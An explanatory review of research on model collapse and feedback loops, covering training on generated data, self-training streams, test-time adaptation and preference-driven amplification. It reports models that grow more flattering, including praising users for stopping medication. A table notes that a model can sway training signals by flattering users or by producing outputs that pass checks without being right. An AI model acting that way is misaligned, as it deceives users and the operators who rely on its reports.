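Hardt's results assume unlimited data in every round, so they leave out drift. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove the same condition with finite samples. Their model is much simpler than a language model. It estimates the average and spread of bell-curve data from a pool of unlabeled real and generated samples. With batches of equal size, the estimates still converge to the true values if the real share of each batch falls as 1/ln *t*, but not if it falls as 1/√*t*.

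They also find a threshold at which half of the new samples are generated. Below it, the squared error shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data, though it is larger by a constant factor. Above it, the squared error shrinks at a slower rate. With 90% generated data, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, so halving the error itself takes 1,024 times as much, the same factor as in Hardt's calculation. In their simulation, the squared error rose by 25% before it began to fall.

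In that setting, an operator would gain a great deal from knowing which samples are real. If 90% of a million samples are generated, about 100,000 are real, but Turgeman and Tirer calculate that without labels the whole pool gives an estimate only about as good as 100 real samples would. When less than half the pool is generated, perfect labels give a limited benefit however large the pool becomes.

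### Sampling or choosing the likeliest answer

Many systems output their highest-probability answer instead of sampling, which can amplify a tendency even with unlimited data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the difference with photographs of female healthcare workers. Two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that samples its labels calls two thirds of new photographs "nurse", while one that always chooses the most likely label calls all of them "nurse".

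Now suppose people post the labelled photographs online, and a developer trains the next model on them along with new photographs that people labelled themselves. In the long run, the share of "nurse" labels in the training data approaches these values:

| Share of new labels that come from the model | Model samples its labels | Model chooses the likeliest label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
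| 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 80% | 67% | 93% |

Choosing the most likely label for a photograph is correct 67% of the time, compared with 56% for sampling a label. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore prefer to choose the most likely label, even though doing so distorts the next dataset.

Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a general limit. They call a training method consistently calibrated if the share of a label in the model's outputs differs from its share in the training data by at most a small amount *δ*. Each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the model. Let *x* be the long-run excess of "nurse" labels in the training data. The human labels have no excess, and the model's labels have at most *x* + *δ*, so at worst

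$$x = \frac{k}{m+k}(x + \delta), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta.$$

The model's own excess is then at most

$$x + \delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

however many rounds pass. If the model supplies 80% of new labels, the total distortion is at most five times the error of a single round. Sampling helps because it keeps *δ* close to zero when the model has learned the true frequencies well. For the likeliest-label policy *δ* can be a third or more, and five times that is no limit at all.

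The experiments mostly fit this account. In an image-recognition task where half of the pictures showed dogs, the first model labeled close to the right share of pictures as dogs. After 90 rounds with 80% model-written labels, the model was only slightly more biased, with the share it labeled as dogs up by 0.8 percentage points. Average accuracy improved by 1.6% over the same period because the dataset kept growing.

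In a second task, a model described who was doing what in a photograph. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities for which about 70% of the people in the dataset were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people doing these activities as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models wrote 80% of the labels and 95% when they wrote half. For activities where most people were men, the labels shifted towards men just as quickly.

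They also had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences using two methods of choosing words. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most likely words, while beam search looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. They counted quotation marks, because repetitive text in this task tended to be full of them. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The rise under beam search exceeded their theoretical limit. They attribute this to the lack of a guarantee that beam search is calibrated.

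As a remedy, they trained the model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data, because such models can behave as if they were sampling even when they choose the most likely answer. The number of quotation marks fell to 0.8, which supports their explanation of the cause. But few operators would want to use this remedy, because perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts new text, rose from 32 to 599.

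### The dispute over model collapse

Experiments with repeated training on generated data seemed for a time to contradict each other. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned that indiscriminate use of generated content causes "irreversible defects" in models trained on it. They tested simple statistical models, image generators and language models, using the same number of samples in each round, all from the previous model. Briesch and colleagues note that the damage was milder in language models than in image generators, and that keeping some of the original data helped.

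In the same year, Alemohammad and colleagues' *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* compared three arrangements: replacing real data entirely with generated data, adding generated data to a fixed real dataset, and mixing in new real data every round. They found that fresh real data could keep the loop stable. In almost all of their experiments, too, they used a fixed-size batch of generated data from the latest model and threw away earlier batches.

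In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers rarely throw data away. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on a collection of children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The researchers either replaced the old stories with the new ones or added the new ones to the old, then trained a new model from scratch on the result.

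Replacing the stories made every model worse at predicting the original kind of story from round to round, while adding to them left the predictions as good as before or slightly better. With replacement, the predictions worsened faster when the researchers made the models favour likely words more strongly, which fits Taori and Hashimoto's account. A model that generated molecular structures also did well when data accumulated. But the error of an image generator trained on faces still rose with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement, and its faces lost details such as glasses.

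To explain the difference, Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data from the one before. Let *d* be the number of inputs, *T* the number of data points per round and *σ*² the size of the noise. After *n* rounds the expected error is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

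When each round's outputs replace the previous training data, each round adds its full noise to the error already in the model. When the outputs are added to the earlier data instead, the *i*-th batch is only 1/*i* of the pool, so it adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error as a round of replacement would. The total therefore stays below 1.65 times the squared error from one such round, however many rounds there are.

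One possible objection is that accumulation merely gives later models more data. The researchers therefore tested an intermediate arrangement, in which the latest model writes an ever larger dataset and the original data disappears. The language models still got worse, though more slowly. In linear regression the error grows with the logarithm of *n*. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's, and for comparison its last row shows the approximate error if all the data had been real:

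| What each model trains on | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs, fixed amount | 10 | 100 |
| Latest outputs, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data and all outputs so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Real data only, all of it kept | About 0.1 | About 0.01 |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing cases in different rows of the table. Shumailov and colleagues studied the case in the top row, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that the case in the third row behaves differently.

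The rest comes from how each group defines collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model avoids collapse if its error stays below some limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would have given. After ten rounds the third row's error is about 15 times that of the last row, so that model has collapsed under the second definition but not the first. The second definition is more useful to an operator who wants adaptation, because a model whose error stops at 1.6 times its original level hasn't been ruined but has learned nothing about the world from the additional training.

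A model can also lose variety while its answers seem to improve. Briesch and colleagues' main experiment started with 10,000 true logic expressions. The first model's output contained about 20% fewer true expressions. When each model trained only on the previous one's output, every expression was true again by the sixth generation, but by the 39th the model produced only one expression. A quality check would have shown steady improvement for most of that time. Counting distinct expressions would also have given a late warning, because the count stayed stable at first while the expressions were already becoming more alike.

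Fresh data slowed this loss. In runs that kept all earlier data, variety fell over 50 generations by about 36% when each round added no fresh data or 1%, by 22% when it added 10%, and by 11% when it added 25%. Briesch and colleagues conclude that fresh data can delay the loss but not stop it. Their evidence that it can't stop the loss is weak, because they ran each setting only once and ended every run at 50 generations, while the mathematics predicts that recovery in a growing pool is extremely slow. Their sampling also moderately favoured likely outputs. On Taori and Hashimoto's account, that adds a small error every round, so even an endless run might not restore full variety.

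### What later work added

Most later results support the distinction between replacing data and accumulating it. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse*, a follow-up study, found the same difference in fine-tuned language models and two kinds of statistical estimation. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result for linear regression by showing that, with probability one, the error grows without limit when data is replaced but not when it accumulates. Earlier proofs covered only the average error over many runs.

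However, accumulation is not guaranteed to work for every kind of model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Barzilai and Shamir (2025), who show that the model must meet certain mathematical conditions. Turgeman and Tirer add that, for a given sample size, Barzilai and Shamir's guarantee holds only for a limited number of rounds.

Fresh data has limits too when training is imperfect. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied a common type of image generator, training it each round on a mixture of fresh data and the latest model's samples. With 10% fresh data, its outputs gradually spread away from the true distribution. Hardt's formula seems to rule this out, but it assumes that training adds no new error. If each round adds an error of size *ε* in the same direction and 90% of the old error survives, the total settles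 at

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-0.9} = 10\,\varepsilon,$$

which may be more than the model can tolerate. Turgeman and Tirer saw a milder version of this when they trained an image generator on an accumulating pool. It beat its starting quality in every round as long as some of the new data was real, but when most of it was generated, the improvement eventually stopped, contrary to their theory. They suggest that a simple model and training method may be responsible.

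*Language Generation with Replay* (2026) examines mathematically whether a better learning algorithm could avoid the problem. A learner sees example sentences from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. An adversary may mix the learner's own earlier outputs into the examples. This contamination does no harm if some fixed number of examples is enough for every language the learner might face. If the number needed can differ between languages, a learner can in some cases succeed with clean examples but not with contaminated ones. These are worst-case results about an idealised learner, so they are weak evidence of how often real systems fail. But they show that in some cases no training algorithm can make up for missing records of which sentences the system wrote.

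## Does the harm come from generated text or from the closed loop?

In most experiments on model collapse, the training text was written by a model that had itself trained on earlier outputs, so either fact could explain why later models get worse. If generated text causes the harm, the support company should keep the assistant's drafts out of the training data. If the harm comes from the closed loop, in which each update changes the data that later updates learn from, the company could train on some drafts as long as it breaks the loop somewhere.

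### Training on a stream of one's own text

Luo and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these explanations, using language models that update a small part of their weights while processing text. Each run begins with about 8,000 tokens (words or word fragments) from a book. The model then writes a continuation in chunks of 1,024 tokens and takes one training step on each chunk after writing it. A full stream of 128K tokens, roughly the length of a novel, includes 105 generated chunks.

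Fifteen times during the stream, the researchers measured how well the model predicted later passages of the same book. After each test, they restored the model's exact earlier state so the test could not affect the stream. In the control runs, the model wrote and read its chunks the same way, but the software discarded every update based on them.

The measure is the model's average loss over the *N* tokens of a human-written passage:

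$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}).$$

Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Each extra nat divides the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token by *e*, or about 2.7. Keeping the updates made all three models worse than their controls:

| Model size (weights) | Added loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
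|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.01 nats | About 20 times lower |
| 760 million | 6.00 nats | About 400 times lower |
| 3 billion | 0.40 nats | About 1.5 times lower |

The damage built up slowly. The loss stayed close to the control's for roughly the first 8,000 generated tokens, so a short test would have missed it.

The direction of the effect is consistent, but these figures don't show how the harm depends on model size. The models had different training histories, and in a separate experiment with other books the 760M model's added loss was 1.26 nats instead of 6.00.

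The designers of these models had prepared them to learn during use, so Luo and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, an ordinary open model, with the standard Adam training algorithm. With the larger of two step sizes, training on its own text raised the loss by 1.23 nats. Training on human text with the same step size lowered the loss by 0.17 nats, so large steps alone don't explain the harm. With steps a tenth of the size, the model kept about 83% of the benefit from human text, and its own text raised the loss by 0.03 nats, too small to distinguish from zero. The smaller steps may be safer, or the harm may take longer than 128K tokens to appear.

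### Letting a frozen model write the text

When a frozen copy of the original model wrote every chunk, the learner trained on just as much generated text but could not influence later chunks. The added loss fell to 0.05 nats at 125M and 0.07 nats at 760M, which is 98.3% and 98.8% less than in the closed loop.

Text generated by an undamaged model was therefore almost harmless in this setting, but it wasn't useful either. In a matching experiment on the 125M model, training on human text left the final loss 0.35 nats below the control's, while training on the frozen copy's text left it 0.07 nats above. The information test predicts no benefit from samples generated by a copy of the learner.

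The closed loop changed the weights least, so larger weight changes don't explain its harm. By the end of the stream, the weights had moved 0.9% from their starting values in the closed loop, 1.4% with the frozen writer and 1.8% with human text.

### Reading bad text and learning from it

The frozen copy also wrote better text. By the end of the stream, 99% of the four-token sequences in the closed-loop text were repeats, compared with less than 1% in the frozen copy's. The loop may therefore cause harm by producing text that would damage any model. To check, Luo and colleagues recorded degraded streams and gave them to models that hadn't written them. Each model processed a recording twice from the same starting state, once only reading it and once also training on it.

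In the 125M model, reading the recording without training on it raised the loss on human text by 1.606 nats, because a language model uses the recent text in its context to make predictions. Training on the recording added another 2.268 nats. Clearing the context removes the increase from reading, but the increase from training remains because training changed the weights. In the 3B model, training added 0.19 nats to the increase from reading.

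So badly degraded text from one loop can also harm models outside it. A company that collects text from the web is only partly protected by breaking its own loop, since it may be collecting degraded text from someone else's.

### What a single update does

The cost of keeping a single update, rather than discarding it, depended on what the model had trained on earlier in the stream. At 125M, keeping one changed the loss by these amounts:

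| Earlier generated training text | Change on the generated passage | Change on the next human passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.137 | +0.005 |
| A frozen model's text | −0.145 | +0.002 |
| The model's own text | −0.035 | +0.038 |

In every row, an update brought both a gain and some harm, but the gain was smallest and the harm largest for a model that had been training on its own text. The harm to that model also grew along the stream, from 0.006 nats at the earliest position tested to 0.113 nats at the latest.

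The gradients explain part of this. A passage's gradient gives the direction to change the weights to make the model predict that passage better or worse. In models that had kept no updates from generated text, the gradients for generated and human passages were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of −0.005, so learning one had little effect on the other. After closed-loop training the average was −0.093, so learning a generated passage tended to make the model slightly worse at predicting a human one. The gradients of two human passages still pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.48.

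A short calculation suggests how the loop gets started. Suppose the software samples from the model's full set of probabilities *p*(*x*) and takes a tiny training step on each sample. The average direction of these steps is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\nabla \ln p(x) = \sum_x \nabla p(x) = \nabla 1 = 0,$$

so on average the model stays where it is, as Hardt also found. However, the main experiments used nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens. If *A* is the set of tokens that remain and *p*(*A*) is their total probability, the average direction becomes

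$$\sum_{x \in A} \frac{p(x)}{p(A)}\,\nabla \ln p(x) = \nabla \ln p(A).$$

When sampling leaves out unlikely tokens, each training step raises the probability of the tokens that remain, and the next chunk comes from a slightly narrower model. When Luo and colleagues stopped leaving out unlikely tokens, the added loss at 125M fell from 3.01 to 1.45 nats, but it was still rising at the end of the stream. The calculation assumes tiny steps and a fixed context, which the experiments did not have. Random sampling error may also account for some of the remaining harm.

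### A few bad runs

The damage was more uneven than the averages suggest. Luo and colleagues took passages from seven positions in 24 recorded streams and measured the damage to three receiving models from training on each passage. At the first position, the average and median damage were both about 0.04 nats. At the last position, the average rose to 0.75 but the median fell to 0.006. Only 12 of the 72 measurements there exceeded 0.5 nats, all from the same four streams. Once a stream crossed that level, its later passages stayed above it.

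Most streams remained nearly harmless to the end, but a few went badly wrong and didn't recover. If an operator's updates behaved like this, testing only one updated system would miss the problem five times out of six.

Agents showed a similar split. Qwen3.8-27B, a much larger model, attempted household tasks in a text-based simulation and trained on its own actions. In two of three runs it completed none of the 134 unfamiliar tasks, whereas without updates it completed about 87% of them. In the simulated online shop, keeping every update had lowered the rate of exactly correct purchases. When a frozen copy chose the actions for training, that rate rose to 18.0%, slightly above the 16.0% achieved without updates. The closed-loop shopping agent bought exactly the right product least often, but it had the highest average score when partly correct purchases counted, so an operator who tracked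 only that score would have chosen it.

### Image classifiers that train on their own guesses

Researchers in computer vision had already seen systems deteriorate in this way. A classifier that learned from clear photographs does worse on foggy or noisy ones. Test-time adaptation methods update it during use, without anyone labelling the new images. A popular method called Tent makes the classifier more confident in whatever it already predicts, by reducing the entropy of its class probabilities *p*<sub>c</sub>:

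$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

If the classifier assigns an animal a 60% probability of being a dog and 40% of being a wolf, the update raises the probability of "dog" even if the animal is a wolf. The classifier doesn't affect which image comes next, so this loop runs only through the training targets.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested seven such methods on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times longer than the usual benchmark, in which one kind of distortion gradually replaced another. The paper defines collapse as accuracy falling below that of the same model without updates. On a standard network, six of the seven methods led to collapse.

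The results for one of them, ETA, show why earlier tests had missed the problem. On the usual benchmark it scored 43.8%, compared with 18.0% for the untouched network, but on a longer stream of similar difficulty it scored 1.1%, compared with 17.3%. The seventh method, EATA, which penalises large changes to important weights, avoided collapse on the standard network but not on a vision transformer, a different type of network. Resetting the weights every 1,000 steps gave better average accuracy than any of the seven, and *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a further gain from choosing adaptively when to reset.

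Some methods try to stabilise the targets by taking them from a second network, the teacher, whose weights follow a slow average of the learner's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n} = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{learner}}_{n}.$$

With the usual *β* of 0.999, the original weights make up only half of the teacher after about 700 updates and almost none of it after several thousand. By then the learner's own errors come back to it as targets. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, set *β* to 1, which freezes the teacher. This is the closest counterpart in vision to the frozen writer. For a learner that trains to match its teacher's predictions, accuracy was:

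| Test images | No adaptation | Moving teacher | Frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set, shown once | 18.0% | 27.3% | 28.8% |
| Standard set, shown 20 times | 18.0% | 7.9% | 31.3% |
| The long stream from Press and colleagues | 16.8% | 1.6% | 27.2% |

Updating the teacher more slowly only postponed the decline. In one method, a teacher with *β* = 0.9999 did better than the frozen teacher over 20 repetitions of the images but had fallen well below it by 100 repetitions.

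Much of the improvement in the last column comes from recomputing the network's internal averages for each batch of images, which requires no training. The learner in the table did only about as well as its frozen teacher. It clearly outperformed its teacher, reaching 36.9% on the repeated set, when a different training objective taught it to treat two altered versions of one image as similar. The language model that trained on a frozen copy's text gained nothing comparable, probably because new images are evidence about the world even without labels, whereas text from a copy of the model is not.

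Freezing the teacher can also lower accuracy. CoTTA, an existing method, reached 52.8% on the repeated set with its moving teacher but only 35.4% with a frozen one. However, Sójka and colleagues also compared the two across 40 combinations of method, test set and batch size. Accuracy ended at least one point below the untouched model's in 21 cases with a moving teacher and in three with a frozen one.

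### Do particular habits grow?

A model can predict text well and still become more flattering with every version. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, looked for this kind of change. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) For each of seven traits, they trained a model on examples of the trait, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The traits were flattery, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone they call bliss, contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and a form of misalignment that included reckless financial advice.

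In most of the experiments, each round restarted from the initial model, so the trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text. Another language model scored each version's answers for the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplifying if, in the fourth round or later, the score rose at least 15 points above that of the first trait-bearing model.

When the models trained on generated documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. The clearest examples used 30 documents per round, and with 50 the trait held steady or faded. Training on chat answers was just as erratic. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples, but faded almost to zero with two more. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly constant. This pattern looks like the random drift that small samples produce.

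Reruns of the amplifying chat experiments mostly support that explanation. With the same first model but new random numbers, 43 of 170 runs amplified again, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When Roe and colleagues also retrained the first model, only one of 170 runs amplified. That figure probably understates the risk, because the retrained models often failed to pick up the trait and so had nothing to amplify.

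Preference training gave a different result. The method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer *y*<sup>+</sup> more likely relative to the rejected one *y*<sup>−</sup>. It minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where *π* is the model in training, *π*<sub>0</sub> is the model at the start of the round, *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* (unrelated to the teacher's *β*) controls how closely the model stays to *π*<sub>0</sub>. In every pair after the first round, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model.

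When each round continued from the latest weights, superstitious optimism grew in most settings. Bliss grew strongly, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each round restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly held steady or faded. In the one exception, growth stopped after the second round.

The effect of repeated preference training depends on which model each round starts from. As a simplified example, suppose one round doubles the odds of a superstitious answer, which begin at 1 to 99. If every round restarts from the initial model, the odds are 2 to 99 after any number of rounds. If every round continues from the last, they reach 1,024 to 99 after ten rounds, and 91% of answers are superstitious.

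Roe and colleagues assumed that users always prefer the newer model, so they labelled its answer as preferred in each of these pairs. Nobody compared the answers, so the labels contained no information about which was better. The growth in superstitious optimism was therefore amplification, but the experiment can't show how often real users have such a preference. Superstitious optimism also grew when the rejected answers came from the version immediately before the one that wrote the preferred answers, so the result doesn't depend on comparing the latest model with a very old one.

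Carrying the weights forward was not enough by itself to amplify the traits. When the researchers trained one model continuously on its own documents, without preference pairs, they found no significant amplification. This is compatible with the damage Luo and colleagues observed, because a model's general predictions can get worse without any of these traits becoming stronger.

Amplified models tend to break down, which Roe and colleagues find somewhat reassuring, but some of their own results show that this is a weak safeguard. One superstitious model did end up replying almost entirely in emojis, which any operator would notice. Under continual preference training, however, the scoring model still rated most answers as coherent while the trait grew, although sentences became shorter. Models with amplified flattery also stayed fluent on the surface while praising users for plans such as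 stopping their medication.

### From small experiments to large products

The comparison with a frozen writer is the most direct evidence that the loop matters, and it covers text models of up to 760 million weights and a shopping agent with 4 billion. The household agent shows that severe failures can happen in a larger model, but Luo and colleagues ran it only three times at each step size and did not test a frozen copy. Roe and colleagues trained models of up to 70 billion weights on chat answers, but their continual preference results come from one 4-billion-weight model and mostly from rounds of 40 to 160 pairs.

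Large developers train on far more data than this. More data should reduce random drift, so the rare cases of amplification in small batches are weak evidence about a product with millions of users. But more data would not average out a preference that users share, so the preference result is more worrying for a large product, if users do have a consistent bias.

Most products also take in more outside data than the experimental loops did. The language models in the main experiments wrote 105 chunks and trained on nothing from outside in between. Human text spread evenly through the stream prevented most of the harm. A support assistant may not get the same protection from the new customer message it receives before every reply, because customers mostly send questions. When staff approve drafts without reading them, the assistant's own answers still become its training targets. In that respect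 it is closer to the image classifiers, most of which collapsed even though every image they received was new.

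## Do users' choices and automatic rewards count as outside evidence?

A person who compares two answers and picks one adds information, unlike an employee who approves a draft without reading it. A developer might show a chatbot's users two answers side by side and train the next version on the ones they pick. The model wrote every word of that training data, but the users' choices may reflect facts or tastes that its weights did not contain.

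Curation means selecting among a model's outputs before training on them. It changes how often each kind of output appears, but can't supply one that the model never produces. If a support assistant gives the correct new refund period in 1% of its drafts, an employee who compares two drafts at a time will see it in about 2% of comparisons and can favour it, but the assistant can't learn the new period this way if none of its drafts contain it.

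### How a weak preference grows

Suppose a share *p* of the chatbot's answers are friendly and the rest are formal. When a user sees one of each, the probability that they pick the friendly one is *q*. Both answers are friendly with probability *p*², and the two differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If the next version matches the picked answers exactly, its share of friendly answers is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q = p + (2q-1)\,p(1-p).$$

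With *q* = 0.5, users have no preference and the share stays where it is. With *q* = 0.55, equal shares turn into a near-monopoly:

| Rounds of training | Friendly answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 45 | 99% |

A developer who retrained every week would reach the bottom row within a year. Collecting more choices per round wouldn't prevent this, because the formula already assumes unlimited data.

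The users prefer friendly answers, so the direction of the change is adaptation. But a thousand choices between a friendly and a formal answer would already be enough to identify that direction more than 99.9% of the time. Later rounds mostly remeasure the same preference and apply it again, which is double counting.

The near-monopoly of friendly answers does no harm if every user likes them slightly better. If 55% of users always want friendly answers and 45% always want formal ones, it serves almost half of them badly. The developer's log shows *q* = 0.55 in both cases. Once 90% of answers are friendly, a user who wants a formal one gets two friendly ones 81% of the time and can't express that preference by choosing. Only 18% of pairs then compare the two styles, down from 50% at the start, so the log also contains less evidence about the preference. If users began to pick formal answers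 55% of the time when offered both styles, the chatbot would need about another 22 rounds to return to equal shares.

### What repeated selection maximises

The pairwise formula is a special case of a result by Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. In the mathematical version, a user sees *K* outputs and picks output *x* with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>r(x)</sup>, where the reward *r*(*x*) measures how much users like it. Training on the picks alone gives

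$$p_{t+1}(x) = K\,p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{a(x)}{a(x) + a(x_2) + \dots + a(x_K)}\right], \qquad a(x) = e^{r(x)},$$

where the average is over the other *K* − 1 outputs on offer, *x*<sub>2</sub> to *x*<sub>K</sub>. Offering more options makes selection stronger. In the chatbot example, with *q* still at 0.55 for a direct comparison, an unlimited number of options would multiply the odds of a friendly answer by 0.55/0.45 each round. The share would then reach 90% in 11 rounds instead of 22.

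Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of *e*<sup>r</sup> rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average therefore stops rising only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. The end state is the starting model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, so selection can't make a model produce anything it couldn't already produce.

They also show that when each choice is among very many options, *t* rounds of curated training have the same effect as standard training on human preferences with a penalty of 1/*t* for moving away from the starting model. A developer who keeps retraining in effect weakens that penalty, perhaps without intending to.

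These proofs assume unlimited data, perfect training and a reward that never changes. Under those conditions the loop does optimise, as the title says, but it optimises whatever drives the selection, which may not be what the operator intended. Ferbach and colleagues ran an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and a simulated user, driven by an image classifier, kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, airplanes came to dominate, as expected. When the reward was the seemingly neutral one of confidence in any class at all, the ten classes still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A model's drafts could similarly become shorter if staff tend to approve short ones because they are quicker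 to check.

Making real photographs two thirds of the training data kept the classes roughly equal while the reward rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the real data. The limit applies if generated data makes up less than half of the total when users choose between two options, or less than a quarter when they choose among four.

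The chatbot formula suggests that smaller amounts of real data help too. Let *λ* be the generated share of the training data, and suppose that the rest consists of answers written by people, half of them friendly. The share of friendly answers settles where

$$p = \frac{1-\lambda}{2} + \lambda\,\bigl[\,p + (2q-1)\,p(1-p)\,\bigr].$$

With *q* = 0.55, the friendly share is 69% when people write 10% of the answers and 52% when they write half. Fresh data doesn't stop the double counting, but it limits how far the double counting can raise that share.

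### When tastes follow the model

Users may also come to like what they keep seeing, in which case their choices are partly the model's own influence coming back. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this to the theory. They describe each output by a list of features *φ*(*x*) and users' shared taste by a vector *w*. Users pick an output with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>τ w·φ(x)</sup>, so a larger *τ* means more decisive choices. After each round, taste moves a fraction *c* of the way towards the model's average output:

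$$w_{t+1} = (1-c)\,w_t + c\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1}).$$

They assume a limited number of output types, a single taste for the whole population and a model that fits its training data perfectly.

If the model trains only on curated outputs, any type of output could become the only one that the model produces and users want. Which type does so can depend on the system's starting point. The paper's introduction suggests that even a slight advantage is enough for a type to take over, but the convergence proof is narrower. If the types have no features in common, the proof covers only a type that already makes up more than seven eighths of the output and that users already strongly prefer.

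Mixing in a fixed set of reference data can replace these many end states with a single one that the system reaches from any starting point. The theorem guarantees this if the generated share *λ* satisfies

$$\lambda\left[\,2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}) + 4\tau e^{4\tau}\right] < 1.$$

This requirement is very strict. Even if users never chose one output over another more than 55% of the time, the generated share would have to stay below about 12%. At *τ* = 5, the value used in the experiments, it would have to be less than one example in ten billion. The requirement comes from worst-case bounds, so a system that violates it may still have a single end state.

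In the experiments, an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 produced 10,000 images a round, and simulated users picked 5,000 of them. When training used only the picked images and users preferred airplanes at first, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users preferred cats at first, cats took over instead. With 90% real photographs, all ten classes stayed close to equal whichever class users preferred at first, even though a 10% generated share is far outside the range the guarantee covers. With 50% real photographs, airplanes settled at around half of the output.

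These runs provide little evidence about changing tastes, because *c* was only 0.01. Over 20 rounds, the model's outputs could contribute at most 18% of the users' taste, and Wei and colleagues credit the result to the mixture of data. Fixed tastes would be expected to give much the same result. In a more informative run, with *c* = 0.3, users' taste first moved towards the balanced mixture of images the model was still producing, which slowed the takeover by airplanes. As airplanes became more common, taste moved back towards them. So tastes that follow the model can delay lock-in before they reinforce it.

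A test on text gave similar but messier results. GPT-2 trained for ten rounds on AG News, a collection of news items in four categories, with simulated readers who liked sports. When it trained only on texts these readers picked, sports made up over 90% of its output by the end. Mixing in balanced real news reduced this concentration, but GPT-2's output was unbalanced even when it trained only on real news. With 90% real news in the mixture, world news made up about 12% of its output, compared with 25% of the real news.

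A single end state can therefore still be inaccurate. It depends on the reference data, which never changes in this theory. If the support company used last year's replies as its reference, the assistant would reliably settle on something close to last year's refund policy.

### Which signals can the model influence?

A user's choice counts as outside evidence to the extent that the user knows or wants something that the model did not put there. The same standard applies to other training signals. This table lists them from the hardest for the model to influence to the easiest:

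| Signal | What it can add | How the model can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured outcome, such as whether a customer's fault came back | What happened in the world | By changing what people do |
| Program check, such as a test that runs the code | Whether the output obeys a fixed rule | By producing outputs that pass without being right |
| Expert's correction | What the expert knows | By supplying the draft that the expert corrects |
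| Click or choice | What users like at that moment | By flattering users or changing their tastes |
| Another model's grade | What that model learned elsewhere | By exploiting its habits, or through errors they share |
| The model's own vote | Nothing new about the world | Completely |

The order is only a rule of thumb. An expert who writes a reply before seeing the draft gives a more independent signal than one who edits it, and a grading model that looks up the current refund policy is better than one that relies on memory. A signal that is hard to influence can also measure the wrong thing. A program can check that a reply states the correct refund period, but only customers can show whether they understand the reply.

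An operator with a reliable test can use a model's outputs even when most of them are wrong. If a coding assistant solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including a correct solution, and the test will identify it. Training on that solution can make correct solutions common. If the model never solves the problem, there is no correct solution to train on.

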